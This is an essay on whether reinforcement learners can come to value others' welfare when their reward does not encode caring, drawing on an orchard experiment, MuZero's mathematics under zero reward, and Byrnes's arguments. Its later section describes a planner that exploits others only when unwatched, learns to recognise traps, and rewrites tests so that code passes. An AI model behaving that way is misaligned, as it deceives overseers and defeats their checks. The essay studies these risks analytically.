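# Can a reward-maximising learner come to care about others if its reward does not encode caring?

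## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number called its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Computer scientists use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and many neuroscientists think animal brains learn in a similar way. The reward often depends only on what happens to the learner, such as points won, food eaten or pain avoided. Researchers disagree about whether a learner trained on such a reward could come to care about anyone else. Humans care about one another at least some of the time, and much of the disagreement is about whether they learn to or whether evolution built concern for others into the human reward.

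Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, built a simulated orchard with two agents. The tall agent can reach fruit on trees and shrubs and digest every kind, so it needs no help. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and reach only shrubs, where its attempts to grasp fruit succeed 30% of the time. The tall agent can pick a yellow fruit and drop it for the short one, but this takes time it could have spent eating. Suppose that the tall agent earns one point for each fruit it eats and nothing for anything else. (Mao and colleagues added another term to its reward, described below.) Helping then leaves it with fewer points. It can also harm the short agent without hostility, by stripping the shrubs that agent depends on. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, worked on this kind of harm, a side effect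 of pursuing a goal that takes no account of other agents. The question is whether this tall agent, after enough training, could ever feed the short one for the short one's sake.

### Reward, value and planning

Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, divide this kind of decision problem into four parts: the state, which is the learner's situation; the actions available to the learner; the reward function, which determines how rewarding each outcome is; and the transition function, which determines which situation follows from which action. The learner observes the state, acts, enters a new state and receives its reward, then repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the total reward.

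Reward arrives at one moment, though, and most of what matters about an action comes later. Walking to a shrub earns the tall agent nothing; eating there does. So the learner keeps a value function, its own running estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, and at each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error. In the usual notation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

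Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state and r is the reward just received. The fraction is α, say 0.1, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the learner got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. In the simplest case, a single fruit worth one point ends each episode, and an estimate that starts at 0 rises to 0.1 after the first fruit and 0.19 after the second, gradually approaching 1.

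The dispute is largely about the gap between the reward function and the value function, which are easy to confuse. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the reward function as a thing in the world, while desires attach to the learner's own picture of the world. Learning continually pushes the two toward a match, but the match is never perfect because the learner has met only some of the situations it will have to judge. A learner whose reward function ignores the short agent can therefore, at least for a while, have a value function that takes the short agent into account.

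Some learners also build a world model, a learned part that predicts what will happen next, including what other agents will do. A planner searches over imagined futures in its world model and picks the action it scores highest. MuZero, the subject of the next section, is a planner. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues) classes it among the "model-based" algorithms, the technical name for planners. Imagined futures bring no actual reward, so a planner needs a substitute for reward to score them. According to Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the brain uses a learned reward model, which is trained on situations where the learner did receive reward and predicts the reward in situations it has only imagined.

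A habit learner does not use the world model. It stores one number, based on past rewards, for each action in each situation, and repeats the action with the highest number. This takes little computation, but the numbers change slowly. Gęsiarz and Crockett illustrate the difference with a standard experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for sweetened water, and experimenters then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. A rat with little training stops pressing, but a rat with a great deal of training keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the water. On their account, brains contain both kinds of system, and control of an action passes from planning to habit as the animal repeats it.

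### Predicting, helping and valuing

Words like "empathy" and "kindness" cover several things that a learner can have separately. One is the ability to predict what others feel. A planner that shares an orchard with other agents does better if its world model predicts them well, and this may require some representation of what they want and fear. The planner can have that representation without wishing them well. Millidge's example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a perfect maximiser, which would simulate a person's mental state in detail and use the simulation to exploit that person. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the same distinction in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), a reply to Millidge. Byrnes's example is someone who is very good at imagining another person's feelings and uses that skill to capture and torture them. The two writers disagree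 about whether learning produces concern for others by default, but they agree that the ability to predict others' feelings does not by itself amount to concern.

Prosocial behaviour means acts that benefit others, whatever their motive, and self-interest can produce a good deal of it. Gęsiarz and Crockett illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds with the same partner, a player does well by cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The player should switch to steady defection once further meetings become unlikely. A planner can work out this strategy from its own payoffs, without considering how much its partner gains from the cooperation.

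Prosocial motivation means valuing another's welfare for itself, so that one helps even when helping brings no other gain. An agent with this motivation also needs accurate prediction to help usefully, which may be one reason people so readily treat the two as the same thing. In Mao and colleagues' orchard, for example, all fruit looks the same to the tall agent, so however much it valued the short agent's welfare, it could not know which fruit to pick until the short agent learned to signal.

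### The persistence test

While helping brings a gain, a learner that helps for that gain and one that values the other's welfare may behave identically. The persistence test checks whether the learner keeps helping once helping no longer brings a gain and the learner can know this. Mao and colleagues explain the idea with a volunteer at a charity who may be there only to impress a date. The test is to send the date to work elsewhere and see whether the volunteer stays. If the volunteer has not noticed that the date is gone, staying is no evidence either way. In the comments under his post, Byrnes draws the same contrast between people who are kind out of self-interest, and will turn on their friends as soon as the situation changes, and people for whom another's happiness is a reward in itself.

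In their own experiment, Mao and colleagues made helping require a greater sacrifice instead of removing a payoff. They put a desert without fruit between the yellow patch and the red patch, so a tall agent that crossed to help went without food on the way. The agents trained with deserts of sizes 0 to 15 and were tested with sizes up to 20. The experiment compared three tall agents whose rewards gave different weight to how the short agent fared. As the desert grew, the agent with the heaviest weight consistently helped more than the one with the middle weight, and the agent with the lightest weight did not help at all.

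Mao and colleagues still draw no conclusions about the agents' moral cognition. An agent may ignore rising costs simply because it is inflexible, and they doubt that their tall agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent. They propose a second measurement, which they had not yet made, to check that the same agent responds normally to cost when nobody's welfare is at stake.

Habit raises a similar difficulty. The overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever after the reward has stopped, but this doesn't show that it cares about the lever. The update rule above shows why a habit lasts. With α at 0.1, an action whose estimated value is 1 still has a value of about 0.12 after twenty unrewarded attempts. So a habit learner whose helping used to be rewarded may go on helping for some time. If it is still learning, waiting longer resolves the difficulty, because the habit fades. Many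 AI systems, however, stop learning when training ends, so later experience can't weaken the habit. Byrnes's account of desires in *Social drives 1* (2025) explicitly includes continuous learning, so a desire that stops predicting reward soon disappears.

An experimenter can also leave the act of helping in place but remove the good it does. Gęsiarz and Crockett report an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which the experimenter offset every donation, so that the charity received the same sum whatever the participant gave. Participants still gave away about 20% of their money, though someone moved only by the charity's welfare would have given nothing. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that the act of giving has acquired a value of its own, like the rat's lever-pressing. Continuing to help without personal gain is therefore weaker evidence of concern for others than it looks, and the two changes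 together are more informative than either alone.

| What drives the helping | Helping stops paying the helper | Helping still pays, but no longer does the other any good |
|---|---|---|
| A planner's own gain | Stops once the planner can foresee the loss | Continues |
| Habit | Continues, and fades if learning goes on | Continues |
| Valuing the other's welfare | Continues until the cost outweighs it | Stops, unless gain or habit is also at work |

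### What it means for a reward to "encode" caring

The question assumes a reward that does not encode caring, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same thing by that. The plainest way to encode caring is to have the reward measure the welfare of others directly. This is what Mao and colleagues did. Their tall agent's full reward was:

r′(tall) = r(tall) − β · max( r̃(tall) − r̃(short), 0 )

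The tilde marks a running total of recent reward in which older fruit counts for less, and β was 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the three agents. The tall agent loses points whenever it has lately eaten better than the short agent. How much the short agent eats therefore affects the tall agent's reward, but the term is an imperfect measure of the short agent's welfare because the tall agent could also close the gap by eating less. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes a more direct motivation, to maximise the reward of others, and calls it kindness. Byrnes thinks humans have an innate counterpart, which he calls Sympathy Reward, in which they feel pleasure when friends seem happy and displeasure when they seem to suffer. Sympathy Reward is an example of a social drive, an innate part of an animal's reward function that responds to the states or opinions of others.

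A reward can also depend on approval. Suppose the tall agent earned a point each time the short agent flashed a light in thanks. The reward would have no term for the short agent's welfare, but the tall agent would still earn points by feeding it, as long as feeding earned thanks. Byrnes calls the human version Approval Reward, the drive to have friends and admired people think well of you. The effects of such a drive depend on who the approvers are. Byrnes says that people will mostly agree with those they respect, whether those people think genocide is terrible or splendid, although other innate drives keep pulling norms back towards ordinary human comforts and attachments.

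Alternatively, the reward may depend only on the learner's own food, while the training environment makes that food depend on the welfare of others. If a well-fed short agent chased off birds that would otherwise eat the tall agent's fruit, the tall agent would end up with more fruit by feeding it. One commenter under Byrnes's 2024 post imagines a very social species whose young can rarely look after themselves, so that the well-being of others regularly predicts one's own. The reward function in that species is just as selfish, and only the environment links one individual's well-being to that of others.

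The answer depends on how much "does not encode caring" rules out. If it means only that the reward may not measure others' welfare, a reward for approval could still account for most of the learner's helping. It would then be unclear whether the learner values others' welfare or only the credit for helping, and the test would be whether it helps when nobody will ever find out. If approval is ruled out too, a learner that plans ahead will still help wherever helping increases its reward, but it may not continue once the environment changes and helping no longer does so. If the reward cannot even correlate with others' welfare, concern for them can come only from how the learner's estimates extend to new situations, or from some source other than reward. A reward that is always zero is the clearest example, since a constant correlates with nothing.

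The choice also determines what human kindness is evidence for. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) takes human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. If he is right that those instincts are part of the human reward function, then humans are learners whose reward does encode caring, and their kindness is not evidence that a learner could come to care without such a reward.

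The literature contains four views. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, holds that a planner is indifferent to others by default, because it pursues whatever is rewarded, and that only a suitable reward function could change this. Millidge holds that concern arises by spillover, when a learned reward model that has attached value to the learner's own experiences also attaches it to similar experiences of others. Matthew Barnett, in a comment under Byrnes's 2024 post, holds that people who learn over time that they do not gain by hurting others come to regard it as morally wrong. This is a case of internalisation, in which people come to value for itself conduct they first adopted for its benefits. The fourth view is that a system can take its motives from human examples through imitative learning, which trains it to predict what humans would do or write and then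 to produce it. Byrnes grants that today's language models, which he thinks owe their abilities mostly to such training, are not ruthless by default.

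## What MuZero learns when the reward is always zero

DeepMind's MuZero is a planner that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, at the board games and set a new record for average performance across the Atari games. If every reward is zero, whatever MuZero learns must come from the rest of the algorithm. No published experiment appears to have trained it this way, but its equations and pseudocode are public, and most of the outcome can be derived from them in a few lines.

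### How MuZero plans and learns

MuZero's neural network has three parts. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that stands for the current situation. In Atari the observations are the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, the output of MuZero's value function. In symbols:

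s = h(observations);  r, s′ = g(s, a);  p, v = f(s)

Together h and g make up the world model. For the tall agent in Mao and colleagues' orchard, h would summarise the scene, g would predict what follows from picking a fruit, and f would suggest what to do next and estimate how much fruit is still to come.

To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one state at a time. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest score at every state. When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it runs g and f once, stores the results and passes the value back up. Every action along the path therefore keeps a running average of what the search has found beneath it. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games. The score of an action is:

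score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's running average, rescaled so that the lowest average in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. P(a) is the prior, the probability the policy gives the action. N(a) is the number of visits to the action so far, N is the total number of visits to all the actions, and c is about 1.25. The second term is large for actions with a high prior and few visits, so the search starts from the network's first guess and shifts towards actions that turn out better. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, with a higher probability for actions that have more visits.

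During training, MuZero also adds noise to the prior at the top of the tree, so that it sometimes tries actions its policy would rarely choose. In the published pseudocode, which ipsec reproduces in *MuZero pseudocode*, 75% of the prior comes from the policy and 25% from random probabilities drawn afresh for each move from a Dirichlet distribution. On average, the random part gives every action the same probability.

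The network then trains on stored games, with a target for each of its three predictions. The target for the predicted reward is the reward that MuZero actually received. The target for the policy is the share of visits that each action received in the search. The target for the value combines the next ten rewards with the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later:

z(t) = u(t+1) + γu(t+2) + … + γ⁹u(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν(t+10)

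Here u is the actual reward, ν is the average value at the top of the search tree, and the discount γ is 0.997 in Atari. Training also includes a small penalty on large network weights.

Only the rewards in these targets come from outside MuZero. In the comments under Schrittwieser's *MuZero Intuition* (2020), a reader pointed out that the network seems to generate both the policy prediction and its target. Schrittwieser agreed that the network is involved in both, but explained that the search combines many value estimates into a better policy than the network's first guess, and the network can then train towards that policy. This improvement depends on the value estimates containing information about reward.

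### Setting every reward to zero

The reward predictions are the simplest part. Every target is 0, so training pushes every prediction to 0.

The values take longer to reach 0. With all the u terms gone, the value target is γ¹⁰ν(t+10), where γ¹⁰ = 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.970. Once the predicted rewards are 0, the search value ν is an average of the network's own value estimates, some of them discounted further, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the network trained until it matched its current targets exactly, then played new games to produce new targets, the largest possible value would shrink by at least 3%. A value of 1 would fall to about 0.5 after 23 of these refits and to about 0.05 after 100. States within ten steps of the end of an episode have a target of exactly 0, because the pseudocode assigns no value to anything after the end. Real training moves in small steps and reuses old games,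 so the number of refits is only a rough measure of time, but the values can settle only at 0.

With all values at exactly 0, the first term of the score is the same for every action, and only the prior and the visit counts still matter. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, provide a general result that covers this case. They show that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

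q · y − λ · KL(P, y)

where q lists the values of the actions, λ is a weight that shrinks as the number of simulations grows, and KL measures how far y departs from the prior P. When every entry of q is the same, the first term is the same for every y, because probabilities add up to one. The best y is then the prior itself. The search has nothing to add to the network's first guess, so it returns that guess with noise mixed in. For a choice among |A| actions, the average policy target is therefore:

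0.75 · P(a) + 0.25 / |A|

In a simplified orchard, the tall agent has four actions: drop a yellow fruit for the short agent, strip a shrub, eat, or wait. Suppose it begins with a generous habit, perhaps from earlier training on some other reward, so that it drops a fruit with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.1. After one refit, the probability of dropping a fruit is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.0625, or about 0.59. After five, it is 0.36. Each refit removes a quarter of the remaining distance between the policy and equal probabilities, so the agent drifts towards random play.

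The speed depends on how much noise the designers chose. Stochastic MuZero is a version of the algorithm for games that involve chance. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) mixes noise into the prior in the same way but gives it a weight of only 10%. The table applies each weight to the same starting policy.

| Refits | Probability of feeding, 25% noise | Probability of feeding, 10% noise | Probability of feeding, no noise |
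|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The numbers would be exactly the same for an agent that began with a 0.7 probability of stripping the shrub. Feeding the short agent does not reduce the feeder's reward, since eating also earns zero, but training still does not favour feeding.

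The formula assumes many simulations. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the visit shares match Grill and colleagues' policy only as the number of simulations approaches infinity. With 50 simulations, rounding to whole visits tends to favour actions that are already likely, which slows the drift a little. For the last quarter of its training steps, MuZero also raises the visit counts to the fourth power before drawing an action, which would give an action with a 0.36 share of visits about a 0.72 chance of being chosen. The policy target still uses the original shares, so the drift continues.

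### Small errors can still steer the search

A trained network almost never outputs exactly 0. Its values might range from 0.0001 to 0.0003, and MuZero's rescaling would stretch that range to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling lets one formula work for games with very different scores, but it stretches a tiny range in the same way whether the range reflects error or real differences in reward. An action with a prior of 0.25 and 12 of 50 visits gets about 0.17 from the second term of the score. The best-looking action can get up to 1 from the first term, however small the differences were before rescaling.

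This could preserve old behaviour for some time. If an agent's reward switched to zero after ordinary training, and all its values then shrank by the same 3% per refit, the rescaled values would not change, so the search would go on favouring whatever it favoured before. In practice the old ranking of values should degrade, since each target comes from the value ten steps later and the network fits its targets imperfectly. But the policy is not guaranteed to become exactly uniform, and until it does, the agent may have preferences that come from old rewards or random errors.

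The board-game version behaves differently. Its value targets use the final result of the game, so they become 0 at once instead of shrinking gradually. The search rescales values using fixed limits of −1 and 1, so a value of 0 becomes 0.5, but the pseudocode gives any untried action a value of 0. Actions the search has already tried therefore have an advantage over untried ones. Over 800 simulations, an action needs a prior of roughly 1.4% to get even one visit, and a uniform prior over Go's 362 moves would give each only 0.28%. So in Go the search could concentrate on moves that were already likely instead of drifting towards random play. How the policy changes under zero reward depends on details like these, which the designers chose for other purposes.

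The closest thing to an experiment on MuZero with an always-zero reward is its result on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the first reward is very hard to reach. Schrittwieser and colleagues report an average score of 0.00, the same as for random play, against 4,753 for human players. If MuZero almost never found a reward during training, its training targets were close to all zero. MuZero also scored 0.00 in Pitfall, but random play scored about −229 there, so the penalties had taught MuZero to avoid losing points. The scores don't show how MuZero behaved in Montezuma's Revenge beyond the fact that it earned no points.

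*Value Internalization* (2024) reports experiments, using a different algorithm from MuZero, in which a learner stopped receiving reward after it had acquired a skill. The learner received social feedback on a set of navigation tasks for a limited period. Once the feedback stopped, a standard reinforcement learner unlearned its goal-directed behaviour. The derivation predicts this pattern for a habit that is no longer rewarded, though the speed will differ between algorithms.

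### What the world model learns about other agents

Zero reward gives MuZero's world model almost no training to represent the short agent. The reward and value targets are 0 whether the short agent is hungry, well fed or absent. The policy target differs between situations at first, because the network's own policy does, so the hidden state has to carry enough information to reproduce that policy. This requirement disappears as the policy flattens. A network that ignored its observations and always produced zero reward, zero value and equal action probabilities would fit the final targets as well as any network could.

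This follows from a deliberate choice in MuZero's design. *EfficientZero*, an online explanation of MuZero and a later version of it, gives the example of a self-driving car whose model has to predict every pixel of its video. The model would use most of its capacity on clouds, waving branches and an argument between the people in the car in front. MuZero avoids this waste by predicting only rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to match the true state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observations.

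Even with ordinary rewards, MuZero learns a narrow model. He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then tested how well the learned models predicted the rewards of various policies. The predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the one that collected the training data. A MuZero agent that never helps others is therefore likely to predict the results of helping poorly, even where helping would increase its reward.

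Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, added a training target that does not depend on reward. Their system, EfficientZero, encodes the current observation and applies the dynamics function to the action the agent actually took, which gives a predicted hidden state. Training brings this prediction closer to the encoding of the next observation, and repeats this for five steps ahead. This is self-supervised learning, since the data provide the correct answers. A reward is a single number per step, while a hidden state contains at least a few hundred, so the new target gives the model far more to learn from.

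After about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero averaged 190% of human performance on 26 Atari games with the added loss and 88% without it. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the screen from hidden states. It could reconstruct the current screen with or without the added loss, but it could reconstruct predicted future screens only with it. So a hidden state may contain information about other agents that no training target required, because the representation function passes it on, but the dynamics function does not reliably carry that information forward unless trained to.

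In a zero-reward orchard, this added loss would still train the model to predict where the short agent goes and what it eats, because what the tall agent observes next depends partly on both. (Ye and colleagues tested the loss only alongside ordinary rewards, and how well it would train a model by itself is uncertain.) The values would still go to 0. The added loss changes the network's weights during training, but it is not part of the score that the search uses to compare actions. The tall agent could therefore predict that the short agent was about to run out of food and still have no basis for preferring one action to another.

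A different change would be to add prediction error to the reward. He et al. mention exploration methods that do this so that the agent seeks out situations its model predicts badly. The agent's reward would then no longer be zero, and the agent might attend closely to the short agent for as long as the short agent surprised it.

### A constant positive reward is different

Any constant reward works as well as zero if every episode has the same length, because the total reward is then the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, a nonzero constant reward can favour some actions over others, because the total depends on the number of steps.

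Suppose MuZero receives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount of 0.997, an episode that lasts ten more steps is worth about 9.9, and one that lasts a hundred more is worth about 86.5. Because states after the end have a value of 0, MuZero will learn to favour actions that keep the episode going. With a constant reward of −1, it would learn to end the episode quickly. With a reward of 0 at every step, both episodes are worth 0.

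Even when the reward at each step is constant, the total reward can therefore still depend on the welfare of others through the environment, as in the earlier case of the short agent that chases off birds. If the tall agent's episode ended when a predator caught it, and a well-fed short agent warned it of predators, a constant reward of 1 would be enough for the tall agent to learn to feed the short one. Only a reward of zero, or a constant reward in episodes of fixed length, removes this dependence as well.

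### What the example proves about motives

When the reward is always zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. An agent that feeds its neighbour, one that starves it and one that stands still all earn 0. Training on this reward therefore selects no motive, kind or cruel. Without values from another source, a planner like MuZero would not come to care about others, or become hostile to them, simply because it learns, searches or models the world.

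MuZero's drift towards random play comes from its exploration noise, as the last column of the table shows. Without that noise, the average target equals the existing policy, so a tall agent that began with a 0.7 probability of feeding its neighbour would keep that probability. Basic policy-gradient methods also leave the policy unchanged when the reward is zero, because they change it in proportion to the reward that follows its actions. A learner that starts with human habits, such as a language model that has learned to imitate human writing, could therefore keep them under a zero reward if its training added no such noise.

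The example is also weak evidence about capable agents, because a MuZero that never receives a reward does not become capable of anything, including chess. Byrnes's claim is about planners that pursue some other goal very well, and *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues that such planners ruthlessly maximise whatever their reward function specifies. That argument requires a selfish, nonzero reward.

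The zero-reward case does not refute Millidge's or Barnett's view either. Millidge's spillover requires a learner that has attached value to its own experiences, and without reward there is no such value to spread to the experiences of others. Barnett's internalisation requires cooperation to be rewarded, which never happens here.

### Would AlphaZero learn kindness in a different game?

Two people discussed non-zero rewards in an online exchange about AlphaZero. One claimed that AlphaZero would not learn kindness even if it trained among other agents instead of only copies of itself, because a drive to be kind has to be in the reward function, not just in the world model and the value function. The other objected that AlphaZero plays zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, so nobody should expect it to learn cooperation there. They proposed a different game,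 in which some agents try to win at Go while others try to make a smiley face of black stones on a background of white ones. They argued that AlphaZero would learn in this game to model the other agents' preferences and find ways to reach its own goals that also let the others reach theirs.

The first participant replied, half joking, that AlphaZero doesn't develop hatred or envy either. The reply has some force, because if training against opponents gave a learner attitudes towards them, zero-sum games should produce hostile ones, and there is no sign that AlphaZero has any attitude to its opponents beyond predicting their moves. The first participant then said that the new game would teach AlphaZero to anticipate what the others do, but not to accommodate what they want unless they could retaliate. They also found the proposal unclear because it did not specify which kind of agent AlphaZero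 would be or what reward it would receive. They gave craft brewers and yeast as an example of a non-zero-sum relationship without kindness. Each benefits from the other, and one can describe yeast as having goals in a behavioural sense, but a brewer can look after the yeast while caring only about the beer.

The objection is right about behaviour, since a planner can learn to accommodate others when doing so earns it more reward. Whether this amounts to kindness depends on the persistence test. Suppose AlphaZero earns 1 point for winning at Go and nothing for the smiley face, and has two moves that are both certain to win, one that spoils the smiley face and one that leaves it intact. The moves have the same value, so AlphaZero chooses between them as a learner with no reward would, and nothing in its training favours the considerate move. If the other agents could retaliate in a way that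 threatened its win, the values would differ and the search would favour leaving the smiley face alone. Once they could no longer retaliate, the values would be equal again.

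## The view that a planner values only what its reward pays for

A planner that is sure to win at Go has no reason to spare another agent's smiley face, and Byrnes thinks far more capable planners would be indifferent too. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* presents his argument as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability. Byrnes expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. He has in mind "brain-like" AI, a planner that learns a world model and a value function and keeps learning as it acts.

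### From impressive feats to indifference

Byrnes begins by conceding that ruthlessness is an odd thing to expect, because most things in the world are not ruthless. A clod of dirt isn't, but it also can't do anything impressive. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years, or invented a new field of science, would have to choose long sequences of actions that almost never occur by chance, and there has to be some explanation of how it found them.

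Byrnes claims that only two explanations of a system's abilities work in practice. One is that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. Planners work this way. The other is that the system learned by imitation. An imitator copies human restraint along with human skill, so Byrnes doesn't expect it to be ruthless by default.

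A planner ranks plans by their scores, so it ranks a deceptive plan above an honest one whenever the deceptive plan scores higher. The victim's loss matters only if it changes the score. Byrnes concludes that a planner will be indifferent to others unless its reward function prevents this. Indifference need not mean hostility, and he is happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design chips.

He also thinks that search turns harmless-sounding goals into dangerous ones. If a planner scores plans by whether a person is happy, the best plan is the one most likely to make the person happy, which might be to drug them by force.

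A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan is indifferent to anything its score leaves out, and this is hard to dispute. But the score comes from learned values, and most of the disagreement is about whether those values would leave out other people.

### A planner's choice about helping

Suppose that if a planner helps another agent, the planner loses 0.1 and the other agent gains 10. The planner's reward includes only its own gains and losses, so helping scores −0.1 and doing nothing scores 0. The planner does nothing. Helping would still score −0.1 if the other agent gained 10,000. An act that gained the planner 0.1 and made the other agent lose 10 would score +0.1, so the planner would do it.

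Now suppose the other agent may return a favour worth 0.5 at the next step. If it does so with probability p, and the discount is 0.9, then:

score of helping = −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p = −0.1 + 0.45p

This is positive only when p exceeds 0.1 / 0.45, or about 0.22.

| Probability that the other agent repays | Score of helping | The planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | Does not help |
| 0.1 | −0.055 | Does not help |
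| 0.3 | +0.035 | Helps |
| 0.5 | +0.125 | Helps |
| 1 | +0.350 | Helps |

A longer delay raises the threshold. If the favour is returned after ten steps instead of one, helping is worthwhile for the planner only if p is above 0.57. After sixteen steps or more, even a certain return is worth less than the reward the planner gives up by helping.

Such a planner might help a reliable partner thousands of times. If its world model then predicts that the partner is about to leave permanently, p falls to 0 and the planner immediately stops helping.

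A small change to the reward would make the planner help without repayment. If the reward also counted a fraction w of the other agent's gain, such help would score −0.1 + 10w, which is positive once w exceeds 0.01. Byrnes can therefore accept that a caring planner is possible and that it needs little concern for others. He claims that w stays at zero unless something adds that concern to the reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

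### Why Byrnes thinks rewarding visible kindness is not enough

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that rewarding the planner for behaving kindly and penalising it when it doesn't would not make it care about others. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's visible behaviour or on the state of the world outside it. He says almost every reward function in the research literature is of this type, from game scores to the learned raters that companies use to train chatbots. The reward in Mao and colleagues' orchard is also behaviorist, although it measures how well the short agent eats.

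Programmers call a milder version of this problem specification gaming, in which a learner earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. *Reward Function Design* gives two examples. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a learner could score more by circling to hit the same bonus targets than by finishing the race. A program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can rewrite the tests so that any code passes. These cases show that training follows the reward as written, whatever the designers meant. They are weaker evidence about motives, because a learner that circles out of habit behaves the same way as one that wants points.

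Byrnes applies the same reasoning to honesty and kindness. An overseer can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for detected lies. Suppose that exploiting someone earns the planner 1, that the overseer watches 90% of the time, and that it imposes a penalty of 5 whenever it sees exploitation. Three policies then have these average scores per opportunity:

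| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always exploit | 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 |
| Never exploit | 0 |
| Exploit only when unwatched | 0.1 × 1 = +0.1 |

If the planner can tell when the overseer is watching, it scores best by exploiting others only when unwatched. Watching 99% of the time reduces the advantage of this strategy to 0.01 but doesn't remove it. Byrnes doubts that learning would favour the simpler rule of never exploiting anyone, because reinforcement learners already cope with exceptions. He thinks MuZero's value function can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, and that a much more capable learner could surely learn an exception for unwatched moments.

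Developers could also set traps, in which the planner appears to be unwatched but isn't. Byrnes expects traps to teach the planner to recognise traps. He compares the planner to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded with the front door open, nobody expects a learned dislike of escaping to keep him in his cell. But the comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A planner whose exploitation was never rewarded would have no comparable desire. Byrnes answers that detection is never perfect, so some exploitation will be rewarded during training.

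One commenter objected that overseers only have to be good enough that the learner cannot systematically exploit them. In the example, exploitation is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in five, so the overseers succeed if the planner can never tell when the chance is that low. Byrnes granted that overseers might keep a planner in check, but his claim concerns what the planner would want to do if it were certain of getting away with it. He compares the planner to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would like to go to outer space. It is much easier to stop the child from going than to stop him from wanting to go.

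The same commenter pointed out that training rewards results only within a limited time, so it should not favour schemes that take longer. Byrnes thinks this holds for many current systems but not for brain-like planners, which can judge a plan by imagining its distant results. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan.

### How humans escape, on Byrnes's account

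Humans also plan, and most of them are not ruthless. In the comments under his 2026 post, Byrnes imagines a retired hospice nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter, although nothing outside their own heads rewards it. A commenter agreed that parents would do this but said that many people don't look after their own parents.

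Byrnes attributes such behaviour to the brain's reward function, which he thinks depends partly on the person's own thoughts. His 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds the world model and the values. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply the reward. To reward kindness, the steering part needs a way to detect when the learning part is thinking about another person.

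Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a spider. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view and sends a negative reward, but not one that directly detects the belief that a spider is somewhere nearby. If the belief brought no negative reward of its own, the person would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor sits between the thoughts and the reward circuit. The predictor responds to the belief because the belief resembles the sight, so the belief brings a real negative reward.

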